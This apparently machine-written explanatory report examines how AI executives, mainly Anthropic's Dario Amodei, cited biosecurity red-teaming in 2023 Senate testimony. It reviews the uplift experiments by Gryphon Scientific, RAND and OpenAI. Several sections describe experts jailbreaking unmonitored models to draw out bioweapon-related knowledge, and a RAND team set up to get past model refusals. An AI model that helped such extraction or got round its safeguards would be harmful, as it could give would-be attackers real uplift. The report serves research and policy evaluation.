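# How AI Company Leaders Used Biosecurity Experts' Work in 2023 Senate Testimony

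## What AI company leaders told senators in 2023

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems might, within two to three years, enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. He based the warning on six months of study that Anthropic had done with "world-class biosecurity experts," whom he did not name. Leaders of other AI companies also talked to senators about biological weapons that year, but more briefly and with less evidence. One reading of Amodei's warning is that specialists had examined the models and were worried, so senators had good reason to listen. The opposite reading is that a company with a product to sell and an interest in shaping the rules used the specialists' authority to support a claim that outsiders could not check. The exact wording matters to this dispute because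 Amodei and Anthropic stated the claim in three different ways within two days.

Amodei was talking about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman compared the process to a phone's auto-complete function. The model also predicts one likely word after another, but on a much larger scale. Biosecurity is the work of preventing the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Specialists in that field had worked with Anthropic on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system do harm so that its makers can find weaknesses before others exploit them.

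How much this matters depends on uplift, the extra help a person gets from an AI model beyond what other sources, such as an internet search, already give. If a chatbot recites a paragraph from a standard textbook, the answer may look alarming, but it provides almost no uplift. Amodei did not use the word in his written testimony, but his argument relies on the idea, since he was worried about knowledge that people could not get from Google or a textbook.

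### The hearing of July 25

In 2023, Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member (the senior senator from the minority party). *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Principles for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, 2023) describes the July session as the subcommittee's second on AI, after one with Altman in May. The official record, *Oversight of A.I* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), lists five senators present: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Marsha Blackburn.

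Amodei testified under oath beside two professors, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio had helped pioneer deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and Russell had spent a decade studying how to keep control of machines more capable than people. Both took the biological danger seriously, and Russell wanted regulators to pull from the market any system that helped terrorists build biological weapons. Amodei, the only one of the three who ran an AI company, supplied the test results.

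Anthropic was a small company founded in 2021, and Amodei had come from OpenAI. It was a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and had released its model Claude 2 to US users the same month as the hearing. Axios (2023), previewing the hearing that morning, called Anthropic a self-described AI safety company that had taken longer than rivals such as OpenAI to release products. Hawley asked Amodei about press reports that Google had invested $300 million for a stake of at least 10 percent. Amodei agreed that this sounded "broadly correct" and added that Google controlled no board seats.

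Four days before the hearing, the White House had announced voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic. The companies agreed, among other things, to test their systems for biosecurity risks. Blumenthal opened the hearing by calling the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" and told the witnesses he wanted material for real legislation.

### What Amodei claimed

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei sorted the risks of AI by when they would arrive. Bias, privacy violations and misinformation were already present, while in the long term, highly autonomous systems might threaten humanity as a whole. He asked senators to focus most on the medium term, two to three years out, when AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse it on a large scale. He had evidence of this risk in biology and suspected that it extended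 to chemical, nuclear and cyber misuse.

Amodei began his argument by saying that certain steps in making a biological weapon take specialized expertise that nobody can pick up from a search engine or a textbook. In his spoken statement, he called this "one of the things that currently keeps us safe from attacks." He did not say that missing knowledge was the only barrier, or how much of the protection it accounted for.

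Amodei reported that Anthropic and its collaborators had found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the harder steps, but "incompletely and unreliably." He gave the results only at what he called "a very coarse level of detail" and offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted more. He also said that Anthropic had briefed US government officials, all of whom had found the results disquieting.

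The alarming part of the testimony was the next step, which Amodei called "a straightforward extrapolation." He said, without giving a probability, that there was "a substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces in two to three years if they kept improving at the current pace.

He explained the pace by saying that the power of an AI system depends roughly on the number of chips used to train it, multiplied by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms. He said the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, their speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together, these rates multiply an AI system's power by about 6 to 20 each year. Over the two to three years of his forecast, that is roughly 30-fold (the slow rates for two years) to 8,000-fold (the fast rates for three).

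This enormous range measures the effective computing power used to train a model, not the model's skill in biology. Concluding that a model trained with 30 times the effective computing power could supply every missing step also requires knowing how skill in this domain rises with computing power, and Amodei told the senators nothing about that. The closest evidence appeared the next day in a company post, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). It reported "indications" that larger models were more capable in the areas the company had tested, and said the company expected access to outside tools to improve them further. The extrapolation therefore had some support, though calling it "straightforward" was generous.

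From this Amodei drew three requests.

- **Secure the supply chain.** Congress should protect everything from chip-making equipment to the trained models on companies' servers, so that adversaries could neither buy nor steal them. Developers of the most capable models, Anthropic included, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
- **Test models before release.** New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests, with national security risks such as the misuse of biology at the top of the list. Outside parties and government security experts would take part, and testing would begin at checkpoints during training.
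- **Pay for the science of testing.** Amodei told senators that this science was in its infancy. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, as overseer, and supported a proposed national research resource that could fund work on evaluation in the public interest.

Amodei's strictest request was for a law that would stop a company from deploying a model that failed testing. He conceded in writing that such standards might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development," which he thought might be necessary. He was still asking for the government to have legal power to block dangerous deployments in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

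### The dates he gave under questioning

Amodei repeated the forecast several times during questioning, but not always equally strongly. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing, he tells Blumenthal that the biological risks "are likely to come in two to three years." "Likely" is a stronger claim than "a substantial risk," since a risk can be substantial at one chance in ten. He was speaking off the cuff, and if this was a slip, it was a small one. A little later he compared the same two to three years with the five to seven he thought it might take to move chip production to the United States.

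Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Amodei chose the testing regime. He said he had no strong view on whether a new agency or an existing one should run it, so long as it happened fast. He said of the timing, "I would really target 2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024." He added that "we're going to have a really bad time" without restraints on what people could do with AI systems.

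Two to three years from July 2023 is mid-2025 to mid-2026, so the first two dates restate the written forecast, and the third goes beyond it. "Target" could mean the years when the danger would arrive or the deadline for having rules in place. In context he seems to have meant both, with the danger setting the deadline. Either way, he gave the senators a prediction with specific years, which most witnesses on AI risk did not.

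### Three wordings of one claim

The table sets the two versions of July 25 beside the company's post of July 26.

| | Amodei, in writing | Amodei, speaking, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's record | Anthropic, in its post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in 2023 | Fill in some steps "incompletely and unreliably"; "first, nascent signs of risk" | Fill in some steps "incompletely and unreliably"; "first nascent signs of danger" | Sometimes produce expert-level knowledge, seldom in most areas studied but frequently in others |
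| Present effect on an attacker | Not stated | Not stated | "Likely small today, but growing relatively fast" |
| Forecast for two to three years | "A substantial risk" that AI fills in all the missing pieces | The same | Risks that "may be actualized" in that time |
| Condition | "If appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place" | None in the forecast | "If unmitigated" |
| Result | "Could greatly widen" the range of actors with the technical capability for a large-scale attack | "Enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" | Faster work for a bad actor than with the internet alone, and some tasks otherwise out of reach |

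The largest difference is that Amodei's spoken forecast left out a condition. He told senators that better models would lead to more attackers, while his written testimony predicted what would happen if nobody put guardrails on the models. Such guardrails include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers, and detecting and cutting off users who break the rules. Anthropic said it had already put measures of this kind into its own public model, and that simple changes in training had meaningfully reduced harmful answers. The written testimony therefore describes both a danger and a partial remedy that the company was already using.

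The wording also changed. According to the written testimony, more people "could" gain the technical capability for an attack, but in the spoken testimony, AI would be "enabling" them to carry attacks out. The spoken claim is stronger, because besides technical capability an attacker needs materials, money, a place to work and the wish to kill a great many people.

The missing condition in Amodei's opening statement probably matters less than a hostile reader might think. He was condensing six pages into a few minutes of speech, which makes it easy to drop qualifications. Two sentences after the forecast, he mentioned that Anthropic had built mitigations into its own models. Blumenthal said at the start that he had read the witnesses' written testimony, so at least the chair had seen the condition. Amodei also brought it up again at the end, when he gave Hawley his dates and mentioned having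 restraints in place. Nothing here looks like an attempt to hide the qualification from the subcommittee, but a person who watched only the opening statement heard a starker prediction than his written one.

The omission of the present effect seems more consequential. Of the three versions, only the post compares a person using an LLM with a person using the internet alone, and it estimates that the difference, or uplift, is "likely small." A listener could not infer this from the phrase "incompletely and unreliably," which describes the quality of a model's answers. The estimate would have been useful to senators deciding how fast to legislate, but neither Amodei's written statement nor his spoken one included it.

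Anthropic's post was generally milder than the testimony, but it was stronger in one respect. It said that in some areas the company's model often produced accurate and detailed knowledge at an expert level, which the word "unreliably" hardly suggests. The post's estimate of a small effect was also tentative. Among its future plans, Anthropic listed "a very important experiment," to be run repeatedly, that would measure how much an LLM speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine. This suggests that "likely small" was the judgment of people who had spent a long time with the model, rather than a measured result.

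### What other company leaders told the Senate

Altman had appeared before the same subcommittee on May 16, ten weeks before Amodei. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its most capable model, in March, and ChatGPT had made the company far better known than Anthropic. According to the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Altman said in his opening statement that OpenAI had spent over six months on "extensive evaluations, external red teaming, and dangerous capability testing" before releasing GPT-4. He suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability. His opening statement did not mention biology.

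Altman's written testimony went slightly further, saying that outside "AI safety experts" had helped OpenAI look for problems with GPT-4 in areas that included false information, hateful content, disinformation and information related to the spread of "conventional and unconventional weapons." Unconventional weapons include biological ones, so someone had presumably asked the model about them. But Altman reported no biological finding and gave the weapons work no more prominence than the work on hateful content.

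Ossoff pressed Altman on which capabilities should trigger regulation. Altman, whom The Washington Times (2023) described as reluctant to answer, offered two examples "in the spirit of just opining": a model that could manipulate people's beliefs or behavior, and one that "could help create novel biological agents." Reporters asked him afterward what he meant by "scary" AI, and Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI* quotes him naming an AI that could design new pathogens and one that could hack into computers. In these answers Altman named a risk that any informed person might have named, and he cited no test showing how close GPT-4 came to it. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the other company witness that day, did not mention biology in her opening statement and urged Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

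The Senate heard from Anthropic and OpenAI again on December 6, this time at one of the "AI Insight Forums" that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and three colleagues from both parties had been holding with invited guests. This was the eighth forum, titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios." *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023) explained that the organizers asked participants for written statements of up to five pages beforehand. The list in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, from Schumer's office, includes Bengio and Russell again, along with Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's cofounder and chief science officer, and Aleksander Mądry, OpenAI's head of preparedness.

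Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, expressed less alarm than Amodei did. He wrote twice that Anthropic did not believe the systems of the day posed "an imminent concern." He mentioned bioweapons once, in parentheses, as an example of deliberate misuse, while describing the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had published this policy in September, and it requires stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological material. Kaplan did not mention the six-month study, the experts who took part in it or the forecast for 2025 and 2026.

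Kaplan did not strictly contradict Amodei, who had also said that the models of 2023 showed only early signs of danger. Kaplan's statement was short, the forum's subject was broad, and he spent most of the statement on Anthropic's research into making AI systems controllable. But in July Amodei, the company's chief executive, had called the biological threat grave and close and asked Congress to act fast. Less than five months later Kaplan, its chief scientist, told senators that it was prudent to do "foundational work" in case much more powerful systems arrived. His statement gave them little sign that Anthropic still regarded biology as its most urgent concern.

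In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), Mądry described a team that was just getting started and had four priorities: persuasion tailored to individuals, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. He wanted to move the discussion of catastrophic risk "beyond hypothetical scenarios" and toward measurement, and promised regular reports with the latest evidence. He had no results to give the senators yet, on biology or anything else, and named no outside specialists.

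Of the four, only Amodei offered senators biological testing by specialists as evidence. He did not name the specialists. Late in the July hearing, Blumenthal quoted the phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" back to him and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that the level of expertise had to be very high and said that in biology the key had been "to have world experts and to zero in on a few things," but again he gave no names. The only outside authority he cited on the subject was Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who had raised similar concerns with the Senate in March. Amodei said Matheny agreed about the danger but did not say that Matheny had taken part in the tests. Altman had named an outside tester, the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, but it had examined whether GPT-4 could act autonomously, which has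 nothing to do with pathogens.

Senators did hear from one such specialist under his own name, Rocco Casagrande, who sat on the same December panel as Kaplan and Mądry. In *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, Casagrande (2023) told them that his firm had been working with the developers of leading LLMs since February.

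## The biosecurity testing behind the testimony

Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy founded by Casagrande, had done the red-teaming for Anthropic. The firm had government and commercial clients and had been active since 2005, according to Deloitte, its later owner. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) describes Casagrande as a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic named the firm in July 2023. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reported in November that Anthropic had hired Gryphon for the work. Three weeks later, Casagrande told senators that Anthropic had approached his firm to test its models.

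On April 29, 2024, Deloitte (2024) announced that it had acquired substantially all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's specialists would join its staff. Edwards (2024) noted in *Deloitte Buys Gryphon Scientific in Biosecurity and Public Health Capability Expansion Push* that Deloitte did not disclose the price. The 2023 models were tested before the sale, so Deloitte had no part in that work.

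### Six months of questions

Gryphon started in February 2023, which is consistent with the six months that Amodei cited in July. Anthropic put the total at more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts." That is about four weeks of full-time work for one person. An expert could learn how a model tends to behave in that time, but it is a modest amount of work to support a national security warning, so how the experts spent the time matters a lot.

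The biosecurity experts first worked out with Anthropic which information would count as dangerous, in what combination, how accurate it would have to be, and how often the model would have to get it right. They then used a private version of the model without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public product. They also learned to jailbreak the model, which means wording a request so that it answers something it was trained to refuse. The results therefore describe what a persistent expert could get from an unmonitored model, which is more than an ordinary user of Claude in 2023 would have got.

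Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, built the testing around several dozen questions they wrote to probe critical gaps in knowledge at every stage of making and using a biological weapon. Casagrande told the senators that the models gave useful, accurate and detailed information at every stage. He thought they could help experienced scientists with subjects outside their training, and help people with less training choose an approach and fix problems. One member of his team, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a virus capable of causing a pandemic, found that the models could troubleshoot common problems with the virus at the level of a postdoctoral researcher. This finding rests on one specialist's judgment about one virus, though few people were better placed to make it.

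LLMs choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and invent an answer the next time. Gryphon therefore asked each question at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or fabricated answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical ones nearly always.

Asking a model each question ten times gives only a rough measure of its reliability. If it answers correctly five times out of ten, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. "At least sometimes" is also an easy standard to meet, because a model with a 10 percent success rate still has a 65 percent chance of answering correctly at least once in ten attempts. The more worrying result is that the models nearly always got some critical questions right, though Casagrande did not say how many.

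Reliability matters because, as Anthropic pointed out, doing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. If a model is right about each step of a 20-step project 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all 20 steps right only about 12 percent of the time. An expert can often spot a bad answer and ask again, but a beginner usually can't. Gryphon's testers knew which questions to ask and could recognize a correct answer, two of the things that the people in Amodei's warning would lack.

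### The comparison with older models

Gryphon's most important test for Amodei's forecast was separate. Working with the developers, the firm tested versions of the models that simulated how models had performed several months or a year before. It asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. Casagrande may have meant 10,000 times each or in total, but either is enough repetition to make luck a minor problem. The older versions were significantly less able to answer.

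Casagrande concluded from this that the next generation of models, which might arrive "as soon as next year," would be less likely to make the mistakes seen in 2023. He told the senators that Gryphon had happened to examine the models at a unique moment. He said the firm would probably have judged the risk to be low a year earlier, because the models did not understand scientific concepts then, and that models truly able to help with misuse might already be available a year later.

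This comparison is the best evidence for what Amodei called "a straightforward extrapolation." Unlike Amodei's figures on computing power, Gryphon's test measured knowledge of biology, and it showed improvement within a year. Casagrande did not date the test, so Gryphon may have finished it after the July hearing. He thought the danger might come in 2024, a year or two earlier than Amodei's main forecast.

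But Casagrande gave no scores, so senators could not see how quickly the models were improving or how far they still had to go. More fundamentally, even a model that answered every question correctly might not let someone carry out an attack that they otherwise couldn't. Casagrande was right about the narrower prediction that the answers would get better. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* reports that AI systems scored mostly below human experts on biology benchmarks in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them on most.

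Gryphon also worked with Anthropic on a broader project, holding workshops where more than 20 biosecurity experts discussed which kinds of misuse were most worth preventing and which gaps in knowledge currently stood in the way. Besides weapons, they considered risks such as damage to ecosystems and the recovery of sensitive details that scientists had removed from their papers. The workshops were meant to help Anthropic train its models not to assist with such misuse. They gathered expert opinion about what to guard against, so they could not show how capable the models were.

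### The missing comparison

None of this work measures uplift, which is how much a model adds. To measure it, researchers need a control group of people who attempt the same task without the model. Otherwise, they can't tell whether a correct answer from an LLM gave the person anything that an hour in a library would not have.

Casagrande told the senators that the red-team study could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether an LLM was a better source of it than a search engine or a library. He called it "a major shortcoming of our work so far" that nobody had run a large enough experiment to find out. Still, he wrote that the models' abilities had left him "surprised and dismayed," and he had told Semafor in November that they knew a lot more science than he had expected.

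OpenAI's outside testing had the same gap, with no rigorous comparison to other ways of finding the information. Lauren Kahn, a researcher with expertise in the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction, tried an early version of GPT-4 at the company's invitation. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), she called the detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel" but said she "didn't think it was that scary." Kahn and Casagrande had tested different models and had different training, so their disagreement does not show that either was wrong. Expert impressions could not settle the question because an expert who sees a good answer has to guess what a less expert person would have managed alone.

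### The RAND experiment

The results of two controlled experiments came out in January 2024, about half a year after Amodei's testimony. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the first, an exercise that the RAND Corporation ran with Gryphon's help. RAND is the research institute whose president Amodei had cited in July 2023.

In the main experiment, 12 teams of three researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack. Each of the four scenarios had its own aims and resources. For every scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model that RAND called LLM A, and one also had a model called LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the models, which were current in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per member. The suggested mix was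 one strategist, one person with experience in biology and one who knew LLMs.

Eight judges, four with expertise in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave provisional scores, met for two days to argue over them, and then gave final ones. RAND then multiplied each plan's biology score by its operations score and took the square root. This penalizes lopsided plans. Scores of 3 and 3 give 3, while scores of 5 and 1 give only 2.2, although both pairs average 3. The researchers thought this was fair because an attack needs both the biology and the operations to work.

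Teams with an LLM scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one, a difference well within the range of chance. In the table, a plus sign means teams with an LLM did better than teams with only the internet. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if LLMs made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| | Overall | Biology | Operations |
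|---|---|---|---|
| LLM A | +0.12 (p = 0.87) | −0.50 (p = 0.68) | +0.88 (p = 0.14) |
| LLM B | −0.56 (p = 0.25) | −1.00 (p = 0.22) | −0.25 (p = 0.56) |
| Both together | −0.22 (p = 0.64) | −0.75 (p = 0.37) | +0.31 (p = 0.41) |

None of the plans was good enough to form the basis of an effective attack. The researchers concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not help with planning one. They found troubling passages in the chat logs, but these generally repeated information easily found online.

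Mouton and colleagues estimated that an experiment with 12 teams could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take a sample ten times larger. One point is a lot when the average plan scores about 3.5, so the result is decent evidence against a large effect on planning but little evidence against a small one. The researchers also did not measure how far short the models fell, so the finding is compatible with Amodei's forecast that later models would do better.

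The models' safeguards complicate the result further. LLM A refused so many detailed questions that its users mostly went back to searching the web, and one team said it was hard to use even as a research assistant. LLM B gave more information, but for some users, checking its answers took as much time as it had saved them. A commenter on Lizka's (2024) forum summary of the study, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism attacks*, objected that the finding might not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and whose safeguards a team could probably remove. The objection is fair because RAND measured what the models gave people in practice, refusals included, while Gryphon had set out to discover what knowledge a model contained.

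RAND tried to get around the refusals by adding a team skilled in jailbreaking, which received the highest score of all, 5.24. This is not strong evidence that the safeguards had been hiding what the LLM could do. According to the researchers, the team's biology score came mainly from diligent reading of the academic literature, and the team did not rely on the LLM for the central tactics of its plan. It also started late, and only four judges scored its work, without the discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average.

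Two other extra teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans even with LLMs. These teams were closest to the people Amodei was worried about. But as another commenter on the forum noticed, RAND had no similar team working without an LLM, so these teams might have done even worse without one. The extra teams' results mostly suggest that who was on a team mattered more than whether it had an LLM.

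### The result Casagrande gave the Senate

The month before RAND published the experiment, Casagrande had described it differently to senators. He said that teams using an LLM had planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better" than teams without one, but that there was no significant difference on the scientific aspects. He called the finding preliminary because the experiment had few teams.

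RAND's published figures do not support the claim about operations. LLM A's users scored 0.88 points higher on operations, but the researchers described the difference as not statistically significant (p = 0.14). For the two models together, the advantage was only 0.31 points.

Casagrande was presumably relying on unpublished scores, because he cannot have taken his result from RAND's earlier publication. RAND's newsletter *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (October 17, 2023) had announced a preliminary study by the same researchers, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks: A Red-Team Approach* (2023), but the study's abstract left the operational impact of the models to future research. Casagrande was in a position to know the scores because Gryphon's staff had helped design and run the exercise. Gryphon also supplied 18 of the 45 researchers who played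 attackers and two of the eight judges.

The most likely explanation is that he was describing LLM A's results at an early stage of the scoring. He spoke of "a frontier LLM," in the singular, and LLM A's users beat the internet-only team on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth. The gap might have been larger in the provisional scores. The judges' discussions lowered the scores by more than half a point on average, and if they lowered some teams' scores more than others, an apparent advantage could have shrunk. However, Mouton and colleagues wrote that the judges had mostly agreed from the start and that the changes were modest.

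Other explanations fit less well. Casagrande may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense, but he used the same word in the same sentence to say that the science scores did not differ, and there it reads like a statistical term. He may also have counted the team of jailbreakers that joined late, which had the top operations score. But adding that team to the published scores raises the combined advantage only from 0.31 to about 0.5 points, and the team also did well in biology, which would not match his description. The published figures include only the final scores, so they can't show which explanation is right.

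Even LLM A's advantage may not have come from the model's knowledge. One team using LLM A chose an approach that avoided much of the harder biology and focused on operations. Another got the biology badly wrong, received the lowest biology score of all 15 teams, and then concentrated on operations. The chat logs contained no conclusive evidence that the model had supplied what made the operational plans better.

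The discrepancy matters less for Amodei's warning than it first appears to, because he was worried that AI would supply missing scientific expertise, and Casagrande and RAND agree that the models of 2023 gave no significant help with the science. Still, Casagrande told the senators that a controlled experiment had found an advantage for would-be attackers, which the published results did not show.

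### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared on January 31, eight weeks after Mądry promised senators measurements instead of hypothetical scenarios. He and Casagrande were among its authors. Gryphon devised the tasks, wrote the scoring rules, trained the participants and did the main grading. The firm had now played a large part in Anthropic's tests, RAND's experiment and OpenAI's, so the three were not independent of one another.

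OpenAI's experiment had many more participants than RAND's, but each did much less work. OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. Each participant worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, in a supervised session of up to five hours. The graders did not know which answers came from participants with access to GPT-4.

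Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. The gains in completeness were 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. GPT-4 did not make either group measurably faster or more inventive, and people who had it did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that the difference was too small to be conclusive.

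OpenAI had limited the number of participants, partly because of cost and partly because every run of such an experiment teaches more people about biological threats. This creates an information hazard, the danger that true information will cause harm if it spreads. OpenAI reduced the risk by basing each task on a different agent, so that the answers together would not explain how to make any one weapon. But with only 25 people in each condition, the experiment could detect only very large effects.

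The dispute that followed was about how OpenAI had tested for significance. Researchers who run 20 tests where there is no real effect can expect about one to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance. To guard against this, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Five measures on five tasks in two groups make 50 comparisons, which would lower the threshold for each to 0.001. None of the differences OpenAI found passed the corrected threshold, but the company acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

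Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote contained the real result. The correction is meant for researchers who try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one is significant. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis from the start, that access to an LLM makes people more accurate. Marcus thought OpenAI had hidden a real effect, probably by accident, by using the wrong test, and that readers should be more worried than reassured.

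Marcus has the stronger argument, and one of the best points in his favor came from OpenAI. The company wrote that in safety testing a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm, while the usual statistical methods are built to avoid false alarms. A strict correction makes missed dangers more likely. His case would be stronger if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure in advance, because anyone who picks the measure after seeing the data can usually find one that gives the result they want. Marcus himself called for a larger follow-up with a single test chosen beforehand.

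Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 passed the threshold of concern, against one of the 25 without it, and suggested that this could mean a fourfold increase in success. But only five people passed, and chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to GPT-4 about one time in six. He also pointed out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to getting five tails in five coin tosses, which has a 1-in-32 chance. But the task results weren't independent, because the same people did all five. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task.

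Even if the gain in accuracy was real, it is hard to interpret. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that both RAND and OpenAI had overstated their conclusions, since they had tested planning and the search for information but not the ability to carry out a plan. He also criticized OpenAI's scoring. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, so someone who found nearly everything could score about the same as someone who found nothing. OpenAI reasoned that failure at a basic step would prevent success later, but the rule makes it hard to tell how much useful help a gain of 0.88 points represents.

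The two experiments did not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI's experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while RAND's teams encountered refusals. OpenAI thought this difference might help explain why it had found a slight benefit and RAND none, along with its own study's larger number of participants and use of individuals instead of teams.

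Experts gained more from GPT-4 than students did in OpenAI's experiment, but the results can't show whether expertise or the unrestricted model made the difference. The experts used the special version, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25. If expertise did explain the gap, that would be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that the model mostly helped people who already had the skills. Later research has at least strengthened the finding about experts. Wiblin (2026), introducing an interview on the subject, says that Anthropic has found growing benefits for PhD-level biologists with each new generation of models.

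OpenAI's researchers were also surprised by how much the people without GPT-4 could find. They wrote that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were "already just a quick internet search away," and that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to hold attackers back. RAND's best team had also done well by reading published papers. Amodei had told the senators that certain steps required knowledge nobody could get from Google or a textbook. He could still have been right about particular steps, since he never said which ones he meant, but by January 2024 the researchers who had checked were finding more public information than they had expected.

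## The case that specialist work made the warning credible

The senators who heard Amodei in July 2023 had none of these experimental results. They had only a company's word, backed by unnamed specialists. A warning can deserve attention when someone gives it and still turn out to be exaggerated, so the fairest way to judge Amodei's credibility is mostly by what people could know that year. On that basis, the specialists made his warning more credible, though by less than the phrase "world-class biosecurity experts" suggested.

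### What AI developers could not judge alone

A company that builds LLMs usually can't tell whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. Much biological knowledge can be used for both medicine and harm. A passage that alarms a programmer may come from an undergraduate textbook, while a dull remark about laboratory technique may be what an attacker was missing. Anthropic had published earlier red-teaming research that relied on crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks. Crowdworkers can recognize an insult or a racist joke, but they can't tell whether an answer about virology is correct.

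Without specialists, Anthropic could have raised the alarm over harmless answers and missed the worrying ones. Amodei told the subcommittee that a company can design a test in good faith and learn later that it was unreliable. If he had come to the Senate with only his own engineers' impressions of a model's answers about biology, the senators would have had good reason to dismiss his warning.

This is a sound argument for using specialists, but it supports only part of what Amodei said. Gryphon's virologists and microbiologists could judge whether an answer was correct and relevant. They had no special authority on how quickly LLMs would improve, which was a question for AI developers. Nobody could say with authority how much a good answer would help a beginner, because nobody had run the experiment. The experts' prestige could easily have led a listener to trust the forecast as well as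 the study.

Specialists can also disagree, and Amodei did not say whether his had. When Anthropic tested a 2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it again used "world-class" experts and reported that their conclusions were "mixed." Some saw improvement in the model's knowledge of certain aspects of weapons. In a small accompanying experiment, beginners with the model did somewhat better than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A similar statement about whether the experts agreed would have helped the senators in 2023, since "experts found" can describe a unanimous panel or a narrow majority.

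### A named expert and his surprise

Casagrande's supporters can find much to cite in the December statement he signed. He was a former weapons inspector whose firm had government clients, so a false alarm could have damaged his reputation. The words "surprised and dismayed" suggest that he had expected to find less danger, and a warning is more informative when it comes from someone who had to change his mind. He also volunteered the "major shortcoming" in the work, which a person trying to frighten the Senate could have left out.

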